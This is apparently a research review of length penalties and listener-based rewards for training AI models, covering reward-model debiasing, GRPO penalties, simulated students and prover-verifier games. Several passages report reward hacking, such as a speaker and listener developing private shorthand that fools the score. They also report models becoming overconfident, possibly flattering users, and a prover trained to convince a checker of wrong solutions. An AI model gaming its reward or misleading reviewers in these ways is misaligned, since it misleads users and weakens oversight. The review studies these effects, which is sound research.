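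Word count ranks the two answers correctly for the expert but backward for the beginner. Adjusting for density would help a little, but any score computed from the text alone is the same for both readers, so it can't rank the answers correctly for each of them. It would be better to measure how long each person takes and check what they understood, because a beginner who wrongly guesses that "index-preserving" means the command is always safe will finish very quickly.

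## Can a penalty on length restore appropriate brevity?

Length penalties can stop an assistant's answers from growing longer during training, and the better ones do so without making the answers worse. But they don't make an answer the right length for its reader, because none of them uses information about the reader. Some also cause new faults, such as overconfidence.

### Removing length from the reward model

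If a reward model favors long answers, the most direct remedy is to correct it. ODIN, a method from 2024, trains a reward model to give separate scores for quality and length. Developers then discard the length score when they train the assistant, as described in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025).

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model that already exists. They compare its internal activity, a list of numbers $h$, on verbose and concise versions of the same correct answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $p$ that represents verbosity, scaled so that $p$ has length 1. They then remove the part of $h$ that lies in this direction before the model computes its score:

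$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This changes how the reward model scores whatever text it reads, which for an ordinary assistant is the final answer.

Such corrections are often incomplete. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several of them, and even the best left a correlation of 0.468 between score and length.

A correction can also look better than it is. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. It cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all the AlpacaEval prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now gave shorter ones higher scores, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The correlation within each prompt affects the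 assistant because training methods like GRPO compare answers to the same prompt.

Small errors matter because training amplifies them. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the reward came from a critic, a model that estimates how good a response is. This critic was biased toward short responses. Responses became 35% shorter during training with no correction for length and 34% longer with the full correction, while two partial corrections changed length by −4% and +13%. A developer could therefore get almost any length by adjusting the correction. But keeping length constant isn't necessarily the right goal, because the fully corrected version had the highest accuracy for most of its run.

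### Subtracting a penalty

Developers can instead leave the reward model alone and subtract a penalty for each token during training. If an answer of $\ell$ tokens earns a reward $R$, the new reward is

$$R' = R - \lambda \ell$$

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else a length penalty changes. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small assistant that doesn't produce a reasoning trace, with GRPO and the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B. They set the penalty to 0, 4 or 8 per 100 tokens and ran each version four times with different random seeds.

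| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

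Confidence rose because the model learned to drop hedges, which lower its reward in two ways. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models, including this one, gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated outright than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". At its strongest setting, the length penalty also subtracts 0.8 points for ten tokens of hedging. Dropping hedges doesn't explain the lost accuracy, because it doesn't change whether an answer is correct.

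Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases like this, where correcting one bias pushes training toward another. They also looked for flattery in 14,375 responses by eight models to people who had described a conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty might encourage flattery. In the training experiment, however, flattery didn't change significantly.

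They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from one that has only moved the bias. The same corrected reward model can have either effect, depending on which assistant a developer trains with it. The remedy is to examine the trained assistant's own answers and measure traits such as confidence and flattery as well as length and quality. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough of this evidence to show that it had worked. The training experiment used one small model, and a larger one might lose less accuracy.

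### Penalizing only correct answers

Subtracting a length penalty from the reward causes a different problem in reasoning training. Suppose a model gets all eight attempts at a hard problem wrong. If the reward depends only on correctness, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With the penalty, the shortest wrong attempt scores highest, so the model learns to give up sooner.

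Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, saw something similar on logic puzzles. They used a length reward from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model by the Chinese company Moonshot. This reward also penalizes long wrong answers. When they applied it from the start of training, outputs quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable or fell. Kimi's developers had applied it only in a later stage.

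Yuan and colleagues therefore limit the penalty in three ways. It applies only to correct attempts, only if they are longer than the shortest correct one by more than a tolerance $\tau$, and only while the model's accuracy is close to its best so far. When the penalty is active, a correct attempt of length $\ell$ earns its usual reward plus

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } \ell \le \ell_{\min} + \tau \\[4pt] 0.5 - \dfrac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

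where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest correct attempts. If the correct attempts have 400, 550, 700 and 1,000 tokens and the tolerance is 200, they earn 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The second loses nothing for being a little longer than the first.

On the logic puzzles, this raised accuracy to 93%, from 79% with ordinary reasoning training. The average output fell from 1,477 tokens to 889 during training, and from 2,632 to 535 for the trained model. In three mathematics experiments, outputs during training became 11% to 33% shorter and accuracy hardly changed. Outputs were shortest with no tolerance, but performance suffered.

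The method measures the combined length of the trace and final answer, so it doesn't distinguish a shorter explanation from shorter working. Yuan and colleagues also caution that it suits tasks with checkable answers, and that dialogue may have no clear "shortest correct answer".

A length penalty can lower accuracy even when it spares wrong answers. Arora and Zanette's earlier method, described in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), also penalizes only correct answers, based on how their length compares with the average for that question. When Yuan and colleagues tried it in one of the mathematics experiments, it halved the length of the final model's outputs but lowered average accuracy from 47% to 35%.

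*Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, explains one way this can go wrong. Its developers gave a correct attempt a reward of 1 if it was no longer than the median correct attempt, and 0.5 if it was longer. Wrong attempts earned 0. Suppose six of eight attempts are correct, three short and three long. The average reward is

$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0}{8} \approx 0.56$$

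The long correct attempts earn 0.5, which is below this average, so GRPO makes them less likely even though they are right. In general, if a fraction $p$ of attempts are correct, a fraction $q$ of those are short, and long ones lose $\lambda$, this happens when

$$p > \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda(1-q)}$$

With these numbers, it happens once the model solves a problem more than two-thirds of the time. The easier the problem, the more likely the model is to learn that longer correct solutions are bad.

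This penalty also discourages a solution that a school pupil can follow if it is longer than one that only a mathematician can follow. *Think Twice* proposes never giving a correct attempt a negative advantage, which removes the direct pressure against the longer solution but still rewards the shorter one.

### Rescaling rewards within a group

A penalty for correct answers needs a clear line between right and wrong, but a reward model gives scores on a continuous scale. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, introduced a method called GR³ that works with both. It multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

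$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the model's answers to the same prompt. With $\alpha = 0.33$, a setting they recommend after trying several, the factor is 0.75 for an answer of average length and 0.60 for one twice as long. The longer answer must therefore score about 25% higher to earn the same reward. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 earns 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by making wrong answers shorter.

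Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, using either ordinary GRPO or GR³. They turned off the model's thinking mode, so the lengths are for final answers only. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model as the judge.

| | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
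| GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the answers. GR³ kept them almost the same length and scored slightly higher, so the extra 1,100 or so tokens on Arena-Hard evidently weren't needed for the improvement. The doubling also shows that training on a reward model's scores can make answers much longer even when those scores correlate only weakly with length, as Skywork-Llama-8B's did in Fein and colleagues' test on open-ended prompts.

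The result doesn't show that 1,171 tokens was the right length. GR³ compares each answer with the model's other answers, so if all of them explain what a commit is, none loses reward relative to the others for doing so. A better overall score also doesn't rule out the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues found.

GR³ can shorten reasoning traces too. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, it raised the accuracy of a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 39.4% to 46.9% while cutting average output from 14,032 tokens to 8,582. Four other models, built from the same starting model with methods that focus more on length, scored between 35.6% and 39.3%. On an easier set of mathematics problems, two of those four slightly outscored the starting model. Heavy compression may therefore reduce accuracy more on hard problems, though other teams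 trained the four models, and differences in their training could also explain the results.

### Does brevity make answers more accurate?

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that telling four larger models to be brief (for example, to use under 50 words for mathematics) raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points, from about 40% to 66%. This gain was measured on a small and unusual set of problems. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense, then selected the 115 on which small models had done better than large ones. With the same instruction, the accuracy of three small models on these problems fell slightly, from 84% to 81%.

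The experiment used problems on which large models had failed, so they had plenty of room to improve. It can't show what brevity would do on the other 1,370 problems, where shorter answers might well make large models less accurate. Hakim attributes the large models' mistakes to writing too much. That may be true of some problems, but brevity didn't help on the reading questions, which require combining information from several sentences. Asking for the answer alone, with no working, lowered accuracy for both large and small models.

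These models had no separate reasoning trace, so an instruction to be brief shortened the working along with the explanation. In a reasoning model, the trace can hold the working, so the final answer can be short without losing accuracy. Developers could therefore penalize only the final answer's length, but the penalties for reasoning training described above apply to the whole output. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) notes that simply combining such a penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance.

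Shortening the trace can also change how a model behaves. The LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl* describes training two small reasoning models on mathematics with a length penalty. Afterward, the models were more likely to take shortcuts, but their traces were also more likely to mention using a hint when they had used one to answer a question. This improvement grew roughly in line with the reduction in length.

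### Training models to obey a stated length

All the methods so far assume that the developer can decide which lengths to reward. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, argue that many requests have no single right length. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. They therefore train models to follow a length limit stated in the prompt.

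They start with ordinary preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred answer $y^w$ and a rejected answer $y^l$. They add an instruction to use at most $n$ words, which can change which answer should win. If the preferred answer is the longer one, the new winner is

$$y^{w\prime} = \begin{cases} y^w & \text{if } n \ge \text{len}(y^w) \\ y^l & \text{if } \text{len}(y^l) \le n < \text{len}(y^w) \end{cases}$$

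Suppose raters preferred a 200-word answer to an 80-word one. The longer answer still wins under a limit of 210 words, but the shorter one wins under a limit of 120. The model learns from both cases and from the original pair with no limit, so it can't do well by always writing long or always writing short.

The training worked well on final answers. According to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters exceeded the limit on 65.8% of prompts after ordinary DPO, but on only 7.1% after this training. A version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it on 49.3%. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth of their usual length, the ordinary DPO model exceeded nearly all of them, while the newly trained model exceeded fewer than 10%. Without a stated limit, the newly trained model won slightly more of its AlpacaEval comparisons than the ordinary DPO model.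 Two smaller models won fewer than their ordinary DPO versions, but not after the correction for length.

Reasoning training may even help models keep to a stated length. *LIFEBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models did this better than the other kinds of model it tested. This counts against the hypothesis, at least for length instructions, and contrasts with the losses in instruction-following that Fu and colleagues measured after reasoning training. Most of the models tested in *LIFEBench* still had difficulty with very short limits.

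### The same reward for every reader

Apart from a stated limit, these methods base the reward on the prompt, the answer's length, and its correctness or score. None of that differs between an expert and a novice who both ask how to undo the last commit. Take the two answers from the opening example: the command alone, which is 4 words, and the beginner's explanation, which is 56. If a program checks only that the command is right, both earn 1 before rescaling. With these two answers as the group, GR³ turns those rewards into

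$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.33 \times 4/30} \approx 0.96 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1 + 0.33 \times 56/30} \approx 0.62$$

so the model learns to give everyone the bare command. Now suppose a reward model scores the command 0.5 and the explanation 0.8. After rescaling, the explanation wins by 0.50 to 0.48, and the model learns to give everyone the explanation. Changing $\alpha$ changes which reader gets the wrong answer. If a prompt does reveal that the user is a beginner, the model could learn to respond differently, but only if the score before rescaling already depends on that clue.

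Adapting the penalty to the question's difficulty doesn't solve this. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) increases the penalty when the model gets more of its attempts right. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) goes further and rewards extra length on questions where longer reasoning improves accuracy. Both measure how hard a question is for the model rather than for the reader. A capable model can easily answer a question about undoing a commit, so these methods would push hardest for brevity there, even though a novice may need several sentences.

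In the Citicorp example, a speaker needed both a reason to use fewer words and correct beliefs about the listener. Length penalties supply only the reason to use fewer words. A stated limit lets readers influence the answer, but it relies on them knowing how much explanation they need. An expert can safely ask for one line, but a beginner who does the same may not know that the `--hard` version exists or that they need a warning about it.

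## What training signals would teach a model to consider its listener?

A model would learn to consider its listener if its reward depended on how much the listener gained from an answer, minus the effort of reading it. Researchers have tested each part of this reward separately, and one team has combined them, but only for describing pictures. The hardest part is finding a suitable listener, because real readers are slow and expensive to consult during training, and simulated readers tend to understand more than real ones would.

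### Rewarding understanding and charging for effort

The general form of the reward is

$$R = \text{what this listener now understands or can do} - \lambda \times \text{this listener's reading cost}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much understanding a unit of reading effort is worth. It resembles the speaker's utility in the Rational Speech Act model, with a test of the listener in place of the probability of being understood.

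Suppose a quiz scores a reader's understanding from 0 to 1, and we subtract 0.001 for each word read. After a 60-word answer, an expert scores 0.9 on the quiz and a novice 0.4. After a 240-word answer, the expert scores 0.92 and the novice 0.8. After the subtraction, the short answer is better for the expert (0.84 versus 0.68) and the long answer is better for the novice (0.56 versus 0.34). Both answers are correct, so a program that checks only correctness gives each a 1.

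| Answer | Expert | Novice | Correctness minus length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 0.90 − 0.06 = **0.84** | 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34 | 1 − 0.06 = **0.94** |
| 240 words | 0.92 − 0.24 = 0.68 | 0.80 − 0.24 = **0.56** | 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 |

The listener-based reward favors the short answer for the expert and the long one for the novice, while a reward of correctness minus length favors the short answer for both.

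Any value of $\lambda$ between about 0.0001 and 0.0022 per word gives the same result here. Below that range the long answer is best for everyone, and above it the short one is. In *How2Everything*, a 2026 paper on training models to write how-to instructions, answers grew to between 1.3 and 1.5 times the reference length when the reward had no length term.

As in the Citicorp example, the model also needs some clue about who is reading. If experts and novices type the same question equally often, the long answer scores 0.62 on average and the short one 0.59, so the model will learn to give everyone the long answer. The short answer has the higher expected score once the model is about 58% sure it is talking to an expert.

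The length penalty should count only the words the listener reads. If the 240-word answer opens with the 60 words the expert needs, and the expert stops there, that answer scores 0.84 with the expert and 0.56 with the novice, the same as two tailored answers would. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) describes a model that simulates eye movements and comprehension under time pressure. A similar model might estimate reading effort better than a word count does.

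### Success and cost in a picture game

The closest existing method is in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which uses a game much like the tangram task. A speaker model describes one of four pictures, a listener model guesses which it is, and the same pictures keep coming back. At each turn the speaker writes four descriptions. The shortest one that leads the listener to the right picture becomes the preferred answer, and each description that is longer or leads to a wrong guess is paired with it as a rejected answer. The researchers then trained the speaker on these pairs.

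When they tested the trained model with people, its descriptions became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, while listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The reward had to include both success and brevity. Training for success alone gave more accurate guesses, but the descriptions were much longer and didn't shrink as the game went on. Training for brevity alone produced descriptions so uninformative that a model listener did little better than chance.

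Vaduguru and colleagues preferred the shortest successful description so that they didn't have to choose $\lambda$, because some ways of combining success and length are hard to optimize. The same method could work for explanations if the reader had to pass a test. With a pass mark of 0.75 in the invented example, the shortest passing answer is 60 words for the expert and 240 for the novice. The developer would still have to choose the pass mark, and scoring a guess about a picture is much easier than scoring a reader's understanding of Git.

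In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) taught models to shorten repeated references without using a listener during training. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mention more than once. About 11,000 training pairs favored the shorter later mention over a repeat of the original. Another 10,000 or so favored the full wording at first mention, so that the model wouldn't use shorthand before the listener could learn it. The second kind might also help keep a model from referring in its answer to an "option B" that appears only in its reasoning trace.

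In a game of describing household objects without naming them, one trained model's messages shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and another's by 14%. People's messages shrank to 17 characters. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the models learned a pattern in human data and don't weigh benefits against drawbacks. Their training didn't teach them to return to a fuller description when the listener seems confused.

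### Simulated students

Some newer methods reward a model for what a simulated reader learns. *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to tutor a weaker one in mathematics. The reward is the student's chance of solving the problem after the lesson minus its chance without the lesson. The teacher reasons privately before each message, and the student sees only the message. A step left in the private reasoning can't help the student, so this reward trains the teacher to include the steps the student needs, which a reward for correctness does not.

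The students differed in the help they accepted. For example, one wanted each step justified, and another wanted a plan broken into smaller goals. If the teacher offered the wrong kind of help, the message never reached the student model, and the teacher received a scripted complaint instead. Telling the student models to have these preferences didn't work, because they still learned about equally well from any style of teaching.

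Training the teacher on students with different preferences made it much more effective. Students solved 36% of the problems on their own and 49% with an untrained teacher. A teacher trained on students with no preferences raised that to 52%, and one trained on students with different preferences raised it to 69%. The second teacher also did better with three kinds of student that weren't in its training.

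This is encouraging evidence that a reward based on the listener can teach a model to adapt. But all the students were the same small model, so they differed in how they liked to learn but not in what they knew. Their complaints also told the teacher what to change, such as "Tell me the step-by-step plan", which few real users do. The final test repeated the problem from the lesson, and the student's input still contained the accepted parts of the lesson.

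Xu and colleagues asked 96 high school teachers to compare replies from the trained teacher model with the original model's, and they preferred the trained model's in 80% of the judgments that weren't ties. The study didn't measure whether people learn more from the trained model. Some of those who chose the original found the new explanations potentially overwhelming, which is a natural risk when the reward doesn't account for the effort of reading.

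### Quizzes for readers

*KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measured what people learn from science writing using comprehension quizzes. Thirty undergraduates answered six questions about a piece of research, read about it, and answered the questions again. Each read news articles on some topics, abstracts on others and social media posts on the rest.

| | Score after reading (out of 100) | Reading time (seconds) |
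|---|---|---|
| News article | 80 | 168 |
| Abstract | 75 | 92 |
| Post or thread | 49 | 36 |

These figures show which text a penalty on reading time would favor with real readers. If the penalty is below about 4 points a minute, the news article is the best of the three. Between 4 and 28 points the abstract is best, and above that the post is. The penalty of 0.001 per word in the invented example is about 25 points a minute for someone reading 250 words a minute, which would favor the abstract. The lower boundary is rough, because the amount people learned didn't differ significantly between the news articles and the abstracts. Someone reading for pleasure would presumably mind an extra minute much less than someone with a broken project.

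Soós and colleagues then built a simulated reader to select training data for a small news-writing model. They kept the articles from which the simulated reader learned something and trained the model to imitate them. People who read the resulting articles scored 88.1% on the quiz, compared with 85.5% for articles from a more elaborate system of prompts. Their scores rose only about one point more from before to after reading, which could be chance, though the gain was significantly larger as a share of how much each reader could have improved. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the quiz from that of fine-tuning on good articles in general.

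The quiz measured something that ordinary ratings miss, since model judges' scores for clarity, completeness and accuracy correlated only weakly with what people learned. Soós and colleagues haven't yet used the quiz as a reward in reinforcement learning, and they warn that a model trained this way might tailor its writing to the questions or exploit quirks of the simulated reader.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

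An answer can also be good because of what it leads to. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating the next few turns with another model playing the user, then rating the whole conversation:

$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\ 1) + \text{judge's rating}$$

The token count covers what the user reads and writes, and the judge is a language model that rates things like engagement.

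In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. In another, the assistant asks what the user wants. A judge that saw only the replies rated the first higher, but the second scored higher in simulated conversations because it led to the right code.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way. In simulated conversations about mathematics, its accuracy rose from 11% to 16.5% while the tokens it wrote per conversation fell from about 3,400 to 2,400. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% sooner than those who used the original.

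This reward covers success and effort, and under it a short answer followed by a question can compete with a long one. But it doesn't measure whether the user understood. The judge's rating could even work against understanding, since people in the logic-problem experiment who found the assistant more engaging overestimated their own scores by more.

### A reader who checks the work

An older method uses a weak model as a checker. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right answer. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

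This supports part of the hypothesis about reasoning training, because it compares one model before and after training that rewarded correctness. But the model had no separate reasoning trace, so people read its working rather than an answer written for a user. The starting model also hadn't had preference training.

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a helpful role, and for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier when it played the opposite role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on the prover's latest attempts and repeated the process. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as the starting model's, and the prover solved far more problems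 than it had at first. It still solved fewer than the model trained for correctness alone, and the researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked similarly well. One as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to check, and one with a ten-thousandth of its power made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that different settings would have fixed both problems. Their method makes solutions easier for people in general to check. To tailor solutions to particular readers, a developer would need verifiers with different knowledge, and the prover would need some way to identify which one is checking its solution.

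### What real users reveal

Assistants already have many real readers, whose behavior gives some evidence of whether an answer suited them. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) proposes a system that infers understanding from the questions people ask and how deeply they follow up. The paper presents no data, and most such signals have more than one plausible cause.

| What the user does | It may mean | It may also mean |
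|---|---|---|
| Asks for a simpler version | The answer was too dense | The subject is hard in any wording, or the user wants to pass it on to someone else |
| Repeats the question | The answer was unclear | The answer was wrong, or the user wants a second opinion |
| Asks "What is HEAD?" | The answer assumed too much | The user has fixed the problem and is curious |
| Skips most of the text | The answer was too long | The first line was all they needed, or they gave up |
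| Says nothing more | The answer worked | They misunderstood without noticing |

A reward for avoiding follow-up questions would also tend to lengthen answers, since ChatGPT and Gemini users who got longer answers repeated their requests slightly less often. But a follow-up question isn't necessarily a failure. A novice who reads 60 words, asks one question and reads another 40 words has done less work than one who reads a 240-word answer. It would be fairer to penalize the length of the whole conversation, as Wu and colleagues do, than to penalize the question.

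Follow-up questions are more useful for correcting answers than for scoring them. If a user asks "What is HEAD?", the developer knows which fact was missing and could make a training pair in which an answer that explains HEAD is preferred to the original. The training data would also have to include pairs from users who typed the same prompt and didn't ask, or the model would learn to explain HEAD to everybody. Randomly showing similar users one of two versions of an answer would also help, because a factual error or a hard subject would then affect both versions equally.

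Liu and colleagues note that an assistant could test its users' understanding, but that this may disrupt the conversation. Few users would tolerate a quiz after every Git command, for example. Developers could instead pay a small number of people to take quizzes and use the results to find out which everyday signals predict understanding.

### Ratings, rules and settings

Ratings from the person who asked would avoid the biggest gap in ordinary preference data. But that person is still a poor judge of what they have misunderstood, so it would be better to ask after they have used the answer. For example, if a user has just lost a day's work by running `git reset --hard`, "Did it do what you expected?" is a more informative question than "Was this helpful?"

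Developers can also use written rules, with a grader model scoring answers against a document that describes how the assistant should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Rules are easy to change and easy for outsiders to inspect. But under a rule like "include what this reader needs", the grader has to judge what the reader needs, and it has no more information about the reader than the assistant does. If both models treat the meaning of "commit" as common knowledge, the grader won't penalize an answer that leaves the term unexplained.

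Rules work better when somebody specifies the reader. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains medical risk predictions to patients, clinicians and data scientists. One model plans the text, a second writes it, and a third reviews it for accuracy, safety and fit with the audience, and can send it back for revision up to twice. The system did better than all 11 alternatives for patients and clinicians, but simpler prompts that named the audience did better for data scientists. The study involved no training, but the reviewer's scores could serve as a reward.

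Naming the reader's group can also backfire. In *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) collected traits of 11 groups, such as a habit of including code, from the groups' posts on question-and-answer sites. For each trait, they compared a model's internal activity when it read a statement of the trait and when it read the opposite. They then added the differences for a group's traits to the model's activity while it wrote, which pushes the text toward that group without further training.

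Nine biologists, philosophers and game developers rated the explanations from 1 to 5. They found the steered ones better tailored than those from a plain prompt (4.17 against 3.12), but less plausible (3.87 against 4.56) and less helpful (3.64 against 4.03). For example, an explanation of DNA for game developers compared DNA to a game's code, then spent most of its length on the code. Rewarding a model for sounding tailored would encourage this, but rewarding it for the listener's score on a quiz about DNA would not.

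The remaining option is to let users choose, with a setting for length or complexity. This respects their wishes, and the model doesn't have to guess their abilities. But one setting covers every subject, and an expert in Git may be a beginner in tax law. Users' adjustments to the setting are also hard to use as a training signal, because people who ask for less complexity don't all want the same changes, as Panigrahi and August found with their slider.

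### When the simulated reader isn't like a person

A simulated reader may understand text that no person could. Soós and colleagues found that a model told to answer like a reader got far more questions right than people did and never chose "I don't know". They brought its overall results close to people's by making it write down what it remembered, answer from those notes alone, and give a probability for each option, including "I don't know". It still couldn't reliably predict which topics people would learn most about.

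Using a weaker model helps only partly. A small model may fail at hard mathematics and still know what a commit is, which makes it a poor stand-in for a Git beginner. The simulated learners in *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) are more promising. They choose answers based on an explicit record of what they have mastered, what they remember from the text and what they have got wrong. A developer could leave "commit" out of that record and see whether reading an explanation adds it.

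Models that make good assistants can be poor at playing users. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the weakest at behaving like real customers, probably because they are too helpful and agreeable. An 8-billion-parameter model built to simulate human behavior reacted almost exactly as real users did.

A speaker and a listener that train together might also develop a private shorthand. They could settle on "soft-parent" for the whole explanation of the soft reset, and their scores would rise while people understood less. Vaduguru et al. and Xu et al. trained only the speaker, so the listener couldn't learn a code. The speaker could still discover phrases that happen to work on that listener. Pal et al. found that models that read the same reasoning trace can also agree on a wrong answer, so the reward should depend on whether the reader is right, not on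 whether it agrees with the writer.

Shorthand is easy to test for. If an explanation helps the model that took part in training but not a model from another family, the writer has probably learned a code. Vaduguru and colleagues tested their model's descriptions on people, who by the end of the game responded faster to them than to descriptions from the model trained only for success.

### Guessing wrong, and asking

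A model that adapts to its listener will sometimes guess wrong. In the invented example, treating a novice as an expert loses 0.22 and treating an expert as a novice loses 0.16. Neither number includes the irritation of being talked down to. Fichtel and colleagues warn that group profiles can turn into stereotypes. A reward based on average results would encourage a model to use any clue that predicts knowledge, including a user's dialect or apparent age. Developers could limit the model to evidence of what the user knows about the subject, such as whether they mention the index.

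The model can ask the user instead of guessing, but asking takes time. In the example, if experts and novices are equally likely, knowing which one is reading raises the average reward from 0.62 to 0.70. A question is then worth asking if it takes the user less time than reading 80 words. If the model is already 90% sure that the user is an expert, the limit drops to 22 words. Stopping to answer "Have you used Git before?" and waiting for the response could easily take longer than that.

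Wu and colleagues' results show that a model can learn to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, their trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but directly answered only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%. Some people in the writing study complained that it asked for information they had already given. Just telling the original model to ask questions was worse, since people took about 6% longer than they did without that instruction.

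### An experiment to compare the signals

A fair comparison would start with one assistant that has finished preference training and make several copies. Each copy would get the same prompts and the same amount of further training, with a different reward:

- correctness alone
- correctness minus length
- a standard reward model
- a grader with a written rule about fitting the reader
- ratings from the people who asked
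- a simulated reader's quiz score, with and without a charge for reading

An untrained copy with a good prompt should be included too, because a prompt may turn out to be enough.

The simulated reader needs to be tested against real people before anyone uses it for training. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) tested simulated customers by replaying 483 sessions with real people and checking whether the simulator succeeded and failed where the people did. For simulated readers, researchers could give people and the simulator the same explanations and compare their scores on each question, separately for experts and novices.

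The final judges should be people who took no part in the training. Researchers would use a short test to sort them into experts and novices, then give each person a real project with a commit to undo, a message typed by someone at their own level, and one of the assistants' answers to that message. The researchers would record whether the right files were still there afterward, how long the person took, and whether they could say a day later what `--hard` does. Some of the messages should contain clues about the user's knowledge and others none, because no reward can teach a model to use information that isn't in the message.

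To make the results easier to interpret, the researchers should adjust each reward until the answers take about the same time to read on average. Otherwise, a signal could look better merely because it made every answer shorter or longer. They should also swap some answers, so that novices get answers written for experts and experts get answers written for novices. If an assistant has learned to fit its answers to the listener, both groups should do worse after the swap. If the swap lowers success from 80% to 70%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 290 people with swapped answers and 290 without, for each assistant and each level of expertise.
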